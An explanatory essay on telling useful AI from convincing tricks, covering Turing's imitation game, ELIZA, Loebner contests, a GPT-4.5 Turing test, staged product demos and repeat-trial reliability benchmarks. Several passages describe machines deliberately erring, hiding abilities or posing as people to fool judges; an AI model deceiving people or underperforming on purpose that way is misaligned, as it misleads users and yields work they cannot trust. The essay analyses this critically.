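# Usefulness as a measure of AI progress, and how to tell a technology from a trick

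## Judging AI by how convincing it is or by the work it does

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, playing chess or preparing a tax return. People judge these machines either by whether they convince an observer, usually by behaving as a person would, or by whether somebody can get work done with them. These standards often lead to different judgments, which matters to anyone evaluating a demonstration, in which presenters show a system working on inputs they chose. A demonstration gives direct evidence of how convincing a system is, but it may give almost no evidence of how much work the system would do for the person watching.

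In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined a person typing questions to an unseen respondent. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the respondent waits about half a minute and types 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but some pages later he explains that a machine trying to pass as a person would get sums wrong on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. The slow, wrong answer is a very good imitation of a person but useless as arithmetic. A pocket calculator would lose Turing's game with its first reply, yet it is a far better machine for anyone who has sums to do.

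### The imitation game

Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside almost immediately. Answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd. Turing replaced the question with a game for three players. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. If the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, the machine has played well. Most later readers simplify the game to a judge trying to tell a person from a machine, which is what "Turing test" now usually means. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly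 after five minutes.

In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator may ask about anything, and the answers are typed so that looks and voice don't affect the judgment. But a machine can't win just by being right or helpful. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, Turing's example respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. This is a good move because many people would say the same, but it doesn't help someone who needs a sonnet. Correct answers help the machine only if a person would have given them in about the same time, and otherwise they count against it.

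Turing saw part of this difficulty. He considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and he called it "a very strong one". He replied that nobody need worry about it if some machine can play the imitation game well anyway. On that reading, passing is good evidence of thinking, but failing proves little. The reply is reasonable as far as thinking goes, but it doesn't address whether the machine is useful to a customer.

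A determined examiner can find out a good deal by typing questions, so the game is not a shallow test. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and sketched a respondent defending a sonnet's choice of words under close questioning. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended indistinguishability from a person as a scientific criterion. But the result depends heavily on the examiner. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates credulous judges, ordinary people having a friendly chat, from incredulous ones, experts who probe for weaknesses. The same program may pass with the first group and fail with the second, and Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests. Rapaport also remarks that people can converse with today's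 AI systems but still cannot trust the answers, which shows that there is still a gap between being convincing and doing useful work.

### Hayes and Ford's objection

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995) told their fellow AI researchers to give up the imitation game as a goal. Some of their objections concern experimental design. If the judge finds no difference between the machine and a person, either the machine is good or the judge did not know which questions would reveal a difference. Judges also change, because people learn new ways to spot machines as machines take over more tasks. The game also fails to measure partial success. A man imitating a woman would almost always lose if a tenth of his remarks seemed unfeminine, so a research group could improve its program from terrible to fairly good without getting better results in the game. *Why The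 Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes the same complaint about partial success and blames later commentators for turning Turing's "game" into a "test". That blame is a little misplaced, since Turing himself wrote of "our test" in his paper.

Hayes and Ford also argue that to beat a human opponent in a Turing test, a program would have to hide every talent that people lack, lie when necessary and constantly monitor the impression it was making. They call the result "an artificial con artist", and mention a winning program in the Loebner competition, a contest of this kind, that mistyped words and then corrected them at human typing speed. They see little value in an honest success either, writing that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless". They reason that the world already has plenty of humans, and that people often value software exactly because it is unlike them.

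The history of flight offers an analogy for AI. For centuries, people who wanted to fly tried to imitate birds, with feathers and flapping wings, which made sense while nobody knew what kept a bird up. Progress came when engineers stopped copying birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, power-to-weight ratio and directional control as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults. The resulting aeroplane cannot land on a branch, and no aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight by being mistaken for a bird, but airlines don't need aircraft to do either.

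(Hayes and Ford's account of the rules is off in places. They give ten minutes where Turing wrote five, and they turn the forecast into a target. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

"Nearly useless" now looks too strong. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, converse much as people do, and Rapaport describes specialists and ordinary people using them every day for answers and advice. Conversation has turned out to be a convenient way to give a machine instructions. Yet hardly anyone who uses a language model for work would want it to imitate a person by waiting half a minute and getting a digit wrong. Its speed and breadth are a large part of what users want, and they would reveal it as a machine to an alert judge within a few messages. The objection has held up well on the narrower point that resembling a person is different from being useful.

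### Nilsson's employment test

In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the game with a standard based on work. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints a long passage from the article. To pass Nilsson's "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Nilsson chose a deliberately mixed sample of jobs from an American employment listing, including computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, security guard, and marriage and family counsellor. He answered colleagues who might object that this was far too difficult by pointing out that humans do all of those things, and asking what else they thought "human-level" meant.

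Using a fraction fixes one of the game's faults, because a machine that can do a twentieth of all jobs scores higher than one that can do a fiftieth. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), records that Nilsson also loosened the requirement. A machine would need only the capability to automate a job, whether or not anybody had automated it, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear as the making of buggy whips did. Capability is what a system can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone benefits, while usefulness is, roughly, the benefit somebody actually gets. MIRI suggests measuring capability with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. Exams cost much less to run than a year's employment, but they return partway to judging a performance under conditions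 that somebody arranged in advance.

In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) replied directly to Hayes and Ford's remark that there is no shortage of humans. He argued that people may be plentiful but are expensive, and that the prospect of replacing them with something cheaper will keep researchers trying to automate the work employers now pay for. He also expected scientists to keep building models of the brain's functions to understand the brain.

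Nilsson's employment test does not answer the argument from flight. "Dishwasher" is on his list of jobs, and a machine already does most of the washing. Because that machine cannot clear a table or scrape a burnt pan, it scores nothing in a count of whole jobs, even though a kitchen that has one needs fewer workers. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, argues that a new technology often transforms the whole process rather than just doing what people did before, so a measure of human-level abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful an AI system will be. The employment test therefore still partly resembles the imitation game, because it measures machines against human employees. It also requires the work to be done "acceptably" without specifying who has to accept it, at what price, or what they could have had instead.

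In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman later proposed replacing conversation with earnings, which avoids that vagueness because money is easy to count. But a system can earn money for its owner without doing anyone else a service, so the sum earned is at best a rough guide to useful work.

### Five questions for telling a trick from a technology

Nobody watching a demonstration can put the system through a year of employment before reacting to it. Some quicker questions help. A trick, in the sense needed here, is a performance that impresses under chosen conditions but does not carry over to a user's own work. A technology is a method that works repeatedly, for people other than its makers, on inputs they choose, within known limits. Five questions separate the two:

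1. Does it work again?
2. Does it work on inputs the presenter did not choose?
3. Does it work without its makers?
4. Are its limits known?
5. Is it still worth having once the user knows how it works?

Repetition alone is weak evidence that a system is more than a trick. Turing gives an example of what a sceptic might call "an easy contrivance": a machine with a switch that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. It works every time until a member of the audience asks for a different sonnet. The third question identifies systems that depend on a skilled operator to reword requests, discard bad outputs and restart the program when it goes astray. The operator's work is honest, but the buyer will not have that help.

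A limited system can still be useful if the user knows its limits. Google's engineers built their driverless car by first mapping almost every road in precise detail, and MIRI, writing in 2013, classed such methods as "cheats". But a passenger who knows that the car runs only on mapped roads has lost very little. Hayes and Ford similarly defend expert systems, programs that specialise in a narrow field. Critics called these programs "brittle" because they fail outside their own subject, but hardly anyone makes that complaint about other machines. Unknown limits are worse because the user discovers them through a failure, often one that looks just like a success.

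The fifth question needs the most care, because disappointment at learning how something works doesn't prove that it is only a trick. An audience loses interest in a conjuring trick when it learns the method, and something similar happened with ELIZA, an early chatbot. But Turing noticed that people who hear how a machine might perform some mental feat tend to find the method "rather base", whatever it is. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, the AI pioneer Allen Newell and colleagues used "trick" in another sense. They wondered whether chess might yield to a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, perhaps very simple, and very effective. Such a device might reveal little about the mind but would still play excellent chess. The test is whether the user would keep using the thing after learning the method, even if they no longer admired it.

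This working definition draws a difference of degree. For most systems, the answer is a clear yes to some of the questions and a partial yes to others, and the answers can change as engineers improve the system. The driverless car of 2013 was a research project. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, now carries passengers on city streets who had no part in building the car. The answers also apply to only one task at a time. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1976 that a chess program of Grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" an ultra-intelligent machine. Programs went on to beat the best human players, and in 2013 MIRI still thought general machine intelligence was several decades away. The chess programs were a good technology for playing chess, and it was a mistake to extend that verdict to other tasks.

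### The parts of a system and of a test

Applying the five questions to a current system requires a few technical terms, which an office task can illustrate. Suppose a firm wants to match its suppliers' invoices with its own orders.

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next. Rapaport distinguishes such models from the systems in which companies embed them, such as ChatGPT, but then mostly ignores the distinction. That does no harm in an essay on intelligence, but the distinction matters to a buyer, because a model on its own only takes in and produces text and cannot open the buyer's files. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions. An agent is a model that uses such tools to take a series of actions towards completing a task. For example, it might open an invoice, look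 up the order, find that the quantities differ and write to the supplier. The same model may do this well in one scaffold and badly in another, so a result applies to the model and scaffold together.

To compare several products, the firm could turn five hundred old invoices into a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The grader, which could be the firm's bookkeeper or a second AI model, decides whether an output is good enough. The baseline is the alternative with which the firm compares the system, such as the bookkeeper working without AI or the plain matching software the firm already owns. The choice of baseline can determine whether the system is judged a success. For example, a system that takes half a minute to do a five-digit sum correctly is respectable compared with a person using a pencil, but much too slow compared with a calculator.

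## What a chatbot demonstration shows and what it hides

A good conversation with a chatbot shows that the program can produce that conversation under those conditions. People who watch one usually conclude much more. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, is a convenient case for studying why, because Weizenbaum published its method and, soon afterwards, some observations about the people who used it.

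### How ELIZA produced a reply

An ELIZA user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear but little English, who hears "I am" and politely asks "How long have you been", then repeats whatever sounds came next. ELIZA did this with a script, a list of keywords with rules for each one. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often reflects patients' words back to them.

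Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". Weizenbaum traces the reply in three steps:

1. Keyword. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary. "You" is the only keyword here. During the scan the program also swaps certain pronouns, so the sentence becomes "I are very helpful".
2. Decomposition. The script has several patterns for "you", and the program tries them in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires "I" and "are", with any words or none on either side. It fits, and it cuts the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
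3. Reassembly. The second pattern comes with a template, "What makes you think I am", and a slot for the fourth piece. The program fills the slot and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The chatbot's rules don't use the meaning of "very helpful", so a user who typed "You are very Tuesday" would get the reply "What makes you think I am very Tuesday".

A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. Each pattern could have several templates, and the program used them all before repeating one. Keywords had ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have a particular person in mind, and ELIZA could ask who. If a sentence had no keyword, the program typed something like "Please go on" or brought back an earlier remark. It stored reworded copies of some sentences containing "my" for this purpose.

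In the ELIZA dialogue that Weizenbaum published, a woman types that she came because her boyfriend made her, talks for a while about her parents, and finally types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA replies with the best line in the dialogue, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. It reads like a therapist's insight, but "Bullies" matched none of the program's keywords, so it used a stored sentence of hers instead. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told readers that any continuity they saw in the rest of the dialogue was an illusion, since every other reply depended only on the sentence just before it.

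### Why users thought it understood them

Much of the program's apparent understanding came from its role as a therapist. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because one party can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking and doesn't suspect that he knows nothing about boats. A travel agent who gave the same answer would probably lose the customer. The user supplies the knowledge and reasoning the program lacks by finding sensible interpretations of its replies.

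Weizenbaum's instructions also limited what users typed. He describes how first-time users had to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of that role. If someone did, the replies quickly got worse.

People who only read the famous ELIZA dialogue saw a conversation that had been selected further. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared it with papers in MIT's archives and found different earlier versions and signs of editing by hand. In a version from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. But he does not seem to have invented ELIZA's replies. When engineers got the original program running again in 2024, it reproduced the published exchange almost exactly.

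The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant is now called the ELIZA effect. The best-known example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum had written that a program's magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains it in plain language, but IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes users who still felt a sense of intimacy after the explanation. The secretary's request may not mean she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Some users may have found it helpful to put a worry into words, which doesn't require any belief in the machine, but the anecdotes don't settle whether they did.

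*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines and never meant to build a chatbot. His 1966 article at least partly supports this, because it proposes experiments on what makes users believe. Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a better program would have to reveal what it had misunderstood so that the user could correct it. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether the program could draw valid conclusions from what people told it, not whether it could keep the conversation going. ELIZA discarded nearly everything its users typed, so it had almost nothing to draw conclusions from.

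### Weizenbaum's measure of success

Four years before the ELIZA article, Weizenbaum had written about a simple program for gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row. Weizenbaum (1962), in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, began with an observation from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who had noticed, like Turing, that people think less of a machine's behaviour once they understand it. They often feel slightly fooled. In a passage that Shrager reprints, Weizenbaum concluded that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program must be setting out to fool some observers for some time. He then offered a way to score the attempt:

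success = share of observers fooled × length of time they stay fooled

Suppose a hundred people try each of two chatbots, and we score each chatbot by multiplying the fraction of people it fools by the average number of minutes they stay fooled. The first fools 60 people for an average of 20 minutes, so it scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes. The second fools 90, but they catch on after 5 minutes, so it scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes. A program that matches a firm's invoices with its orders and looks like ordinary office software fools nobody, so it scores zero.

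The formula does not depend on whether a program makes anyone better off. The first chatbot would still score 12 minutes if every answer it gave were wrong, provided the answers were wrong in a human way, and the invoice program would still score zero if it saved the firm a salary. A maker can even raise a program's score by explaining less, as Weizenbaum recognized when he joked that programs so badly documented that their own authors lose track "obviously have the highest IQ's". If the second chatbot's maker withdrew the manual, and people then took 15 minutes to catch on, its score would rise to 13.5 and overtake the first chatbot's, although neither program had changed.

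### Contests for seeming human

Weizenbaum's measure was ironic, but the Loebner Prize later adopted something close to its first half by rewarding the program that judges found most human. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, describes the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could yet survive an unrestricted conversation, so they let each entrant choose a single topic. They chose judges with no special knowledge of computers and told them to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Faulty equipment then cut the number of human participants from four to two, and the time for each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

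Both humans ranked higher on average than all six programs. Still, five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Three judges mistook one of the humans, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Weintraub's chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber points out that this is a style rather than a topic, and that it made the program almost impossible to catch. Ignoring a question or typing nonsense counted as whimsical, and when the program happened to type something apt, the judge could take that as a sign of a mind. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested two tests that the rules forbade: typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, and asking the same question several times.

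Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling transcripts of PARRY from those of real patients. This is less surprising given that paranoid patients typically give unresponsive answers. Weizenbaum replied with a parody in which he offered to simulate a patient who never answers, using a typewriter connected to nothing.

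Shieber concluded that the contest had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that the technology was not ready for it. Robert Epstein, the organiser, had concluded from the contest that little progress had been made since ELIZA. Shieber doubted this, with reason, because a contest in which old tricks win is a poor way to detect new methods. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes Minsky's 1995 appeal to Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Minsky also offered a prize to anybody who could stop the competition, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

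Gonçalves thinks such contests owe more to Weizenbaum than to Turing, and reads Turing's test as excluding any machine engineered specially to pass it. Turing gave this reading some support in a 1951 broadcast, when he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's learning so that it was bound to end up in an intended form. The reading is harder to reconcile with his 1950 paper, in which a machine playing the game gets its sums wrong on purpose. Turing probably hoped for something better than Weintraub's program, but the rules of his game don't exclude that program.

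Eugene Goostman, a chatbot created by Vladimir Veselov and two other programmers, used the same strategy with a better character, a 13-year-old boy from Odesa. Veselov explained that a boy that age would know some things but not everything. Judges also forgave his grammar because English was supposedly a foreign language to him. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, 33 per cent of 30 judges took Goostman for human after five-minute conversations, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

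Warwick took his threshold from Turing's forecast about the year 2000, which, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, was separate from the criterion for passing. If fooling 30 per cent of judges were enough, Weintraub's program would have passed in 1991, when it fooled 50 per cent. Soon after the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman how many legs a camel has. It answered that the number was between two and four, maybe three, added a smiley face and asked about Aaronson's job. The reply is believable from a cheeky teenager but worthless to someone who wants to know about camels. The psychologist Gary Marcus was scornful of the announcement but saw a use for the technique in video games, where a believable character is itself useful because the player wants one.

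### GPT-4.5 and the three-party test

Language models can do what Weintraub's program and Goostman only seemed to do. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much stricter experiment with 284 participants, 126 of them students at the University of California San Diego and 158 recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. In each of the 1,023 games they analysed, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the AI half the time.

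"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The long version added the persona of a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, usually writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. The older OpenAI model GPT-4o and a copy of ELIZA served as comparisons. The software delayed every AI message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

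| System | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 73 per cent of games. It won 69 per cent of games with the students, even though they could ask about their own campus, and 76 per cent with the Prolific participants. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators were not simply guessing. The researchers had picked the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, but they then registered their predictions and ran the test with newly recruited participants, so the 73 per cent is not just the luckiest of several results.

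The result is solid evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short text conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later pass in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English. It notes that the earlier passes were all in English, with participants in the United States, and required an elaborate prompt written by researchers. *Who are you?* mentions an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognised bots only 60 per cent of the time.

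It is less clear what passing shows about a model's ability. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They most often explained their choices by the witness's style of writing. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. They argue against the idea that the models won by tricks alone, because a model has to seem more human than a real person each time. That argument is only partly convincing, because if interrogators judge by style, a model with a carefully tuned style can beat a real student who happens to write in full sentences.

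For a buyer, the most useful comparison is between the first and fourth rows of the table. The same model's score rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers told it to write less and show little knowledge of the world. Like the wrong sum in Turing's game, those instructions make the machine more convincing but less useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that such systems could take over parts of jobs that consist of short conversations. They may be right, but an employer who hires someone to answer customers' complaints needs the complaints resolved, and the experiment did not test whether the model could do that.

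### SHRDLU and the dishwasher

A demonstration can mislead even when the machine does exactly what it appears to do. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, also from MIT, controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks. In a dialogue from 1970, a user types orders and questions in ordinary English. The program moves the blocks, works out what "it" refers to and explains its actions. ELIZA could do none of this. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on the website Meaningness, former AI researcher David Chapman calls the dialogue perhaps the most spectacular AI demonstration of all time. He writes that it kept up researchers' confidence for the next fifteen years.

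According to Chapman, Winograd had not deceived anyone on purpose, but by 1986 he had come to believe that he had fooled himself and the whole field, and he argued that SHRDLU's understanding was only apparent. A viewer who sees a program interpret "the big red one" correctly will expect it to understand the same words when they refer to a bus, but SHRDLU's world had no buses. The program could work out what a phrase meant because that world contained only a few kinds of object, and it had a complete record of where each one was.

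Chapman explains the viewer's mistake with an imaginary 1950s television advertisement for people who have never seen a dishwasher. A mother grimaces at a pile of dirty dishes, then the picture cuts to her smiling at a stack of clean ones. A viewer might reasonably picture a two-armed robot at the sink and conclude that it could also vacuum the floor, change the baby and make the bed. The machine is a box that sprays hot water. It gets glasses cleaner than a person does, so the advertisement is accurate about the result. But the advertisement leaves out the loading, which is easy for people and would be the hardest part for a robot, and the big pots that somebody still has to wash by hand.

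When a person does one task well, we can usually infer that they can do similar ones. Someone who can wash dishes can almost certainly make a bed, because both jobs use the same eyes, hands and common sense. The inference is unsafe for a machine, which may wash dishes by a method that doesn't help it make a bed. A demonstration rarely shows the method. I. J. Good wrongly made this inference about chess programs, and Chapman suspected that demonstrations of neural networks would mislead people in the same way. Language models can now talk about nearly everything, far more than Chapman's suspicion would have led one to expect, but their success at one task is still not a safe guide to their success at another.

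### Three recent demonstrations

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which a presenter draws, moves objects and makes gestures in front of a camera, while a voice immediately comments on what he is doing. When he makes three shapes with his hand, the voice identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. Viewers took this for a live conversation. Google said in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it confirmed to Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and text prompts. According to Google's account for developers, somebody tested the hand game by giving the model three pictures together, asking what was going on, and adding the hint that it was a game.

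The model did recognise the game, which was a respectable result. The video did not show that a person had picked the three moments that mattered out of a continuous stream and told the model what sort of answer to look for. Assistants that can talk about live video reached the public later, so the video was a fair guess about the future, but customers could not get one from Google in December 2023.

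In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in California. Bloomberg later reported that people had controlled some of these activities remotely. The robots' hands and balance may have been as good as they looked, but guests who thought they were talking to an AI were hearing a person, so the conversations weren't evidence of what AI could do.

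An OpenAI demonstration from March 2023 has held up well. In a live broadcast, Greg Brockman, the company's president, photographed a rough sketch of a website in a notebook, and GPT-4 wrote the code for a working page. Brockman had chosen the sketch, and the public could not yet send pictures to the model, so sceptics had good reason to withhold judgement. That autumn OpenAI opened the feature to paying subscribers. In November tldraw, a company that makes a drawing program, released a tool that used the same family of models to turn sketches into small working web pages. The pages were prototypes that often needed correcting, but people outside OpenAI were now getting them from their own drawings, which no broadcast could have shown.

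### How to read a demonstration

The firm with the invoices can use these cases when a salesman demonstrates a system. The software opens an invoice, finds the matching order, detects that the supplier has charged for twelve chairs instead of ten, and drafts a polite email. The firm can't tell from this whether to buy the system, but it can learn a lot in half an hour by working through five points.

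1. Who chose the inputs? If the salesman brought the invoice, the firm should hand over some of its own, including a few that gave the bookkeeper trouble. It should also look for restrictions that seem harmless, such as a request to use only invoices in a standard layout. ELIZA's users and the Loebner judges typed whatever they liked within rules that protected the programs.
2. How many attempts did it take? A recording may be the best of twenty, and even a live showing may follow a week of rehearsal on the same invoice. The salesman should be able to give the number of attempts and describe what went wrong in the others. If he doesn't know, the firm has learned only that the system can succeed once.
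3. What did people do? Somebody may have scanned the invoice neatly, written a long prompt for this supplier, corrected a misread figure or typed part of the email. Each of these is acceptable if the firm knows about it and can count the hours. The firm should ask for a run in which nobody from the vendor touches the keyboard.
4. Which part of the job is missing? The bookkeeper should write down everything that happens to an invoice, from its arrival to the payment, and tick off what the demonstration covered. The omissions are often at the beginning and the end. In this case, somebody still has to find the invoice among the attachments to forty emails, and somebody has to decide whether two extra chairs are worth an argument with a good supplier.
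5. What happens on the next similar input? The firm should change something that would make no difference to a bookkeeper, such as the currency, the order of the lines or the word "chairs" to "seating", and run the system again. It should also try an invoice with no matching order at all. A useful system will report that it can't find one, while a system built to impress may, like ELIZA with "Bullies", produce something that sounds right.

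## Testing whether a success repeats

An invoice system that has worked once in front of the firm could have a success rate of 99 per cent or 5 per cent. The firm has to repeat the trial to find out which, and the result depends a great deal on what the firm counts.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. The chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For eight attempts:

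| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.0% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 16.8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

A system that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it will almost never succeed in all eight. If a presenter can choose the best of twenty recordings, even a system that fails nine times in ten has an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one good recording.

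Counting a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds is appropriate when someone can easily recognise and discard the failures. A programmer with automatic tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. But a customer who asks an airline's AI agent to change a flight gets one attempt, and the airline needs that attempt to work for thousands of customers in a row.

The independence assumption is often wrong. If the invoice system fails on an unusual layout, it will probably fail again on the next try, so the firm learns little more from eight attempts at that invoice than from one. The chance of success also varies from task to task, so putting the average into the formulas overestimates how many tasks will have at least one success and underestimates how many will have only successes.

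### Two systems that both score 80 per cent

Two invoice systems could each get 80 per cent of a firm's invoices right but fail in different ways. System A always fails on the fifth of invoices that are handwritten and never on the rest, while System B fails at random on one attempt in five. If the firm ran every invoice through each system ten times, A would get 80 per cent of them right all ten times, but B would do so for only about 11 per cent (0.8^10).

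The firm can send handwritten invoices to its bookkeeper and leave the rest to A. With B, the bookkeeper has to check every invoice, which may cost more than the system saves. But if the firm can catch B's errors cheaply, it can rerun B on those invoices and get 99.2 per cent of all invoices right within three attempts. Rerunning A won't help it read handwriting. The firm can't tell from the average score of 80 per cent which system it has bought.

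*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of whether an agent's success repeats. The benchmark simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct final state. The measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

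The benchmark estimates pass^k and pass@k from more than k trials of each task. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of those contain only successes, so pass^3 for that task is 56/120, or 47 per cent. Every set of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100 per cent. The benchmark's score on each measure is the average over all tasks.

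GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, succeeded on about 61 per cent of the shop's tasks in a single trial but on fewer than 25 per cent in all eight trials. That was a poor result for a shop, but if GPT-4o had been equally likely to fail every task, it would have succeeded in all eight trials on only about 2 per cent (0.61^8). Its failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain tasks.

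*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It gave 11 models three attempts at each of 323 tasks in simulated versions of a gaming platform, a music service and an office meeting system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 72.0 per cent.

| GPT-5.5 on E-Bench | Measured | Expected if every attempt had an independent 72% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 3 | 83.0% | 97.8% |
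| 3 successes in 3 | 57.6% | 37.4% |

So GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on about 58 per cent of the tasks, never on 17 per cent and sometimes on 25 per cent. It behaved mostly like system A, but also a good deal like system B. When the researchers let the models write and run code, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in all three attempts on 68.7 per cent of tasks. The tests are harsh, because an agent might have to make more than 200 changes to a database and get no credit unless all of them were correct, and because the researchers had discarded tasks that a weak model solved easily. An office with simpler jobs should expect better results, and stronger models have come out since.

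### Changing the conditions

Running the same input again catches only one kind of unreliability. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, reliably tapped out the answers to sums, even when his trainer was away. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered in 1907 that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Repeating the original tests would only have made people more confident that he could do arithmetic.

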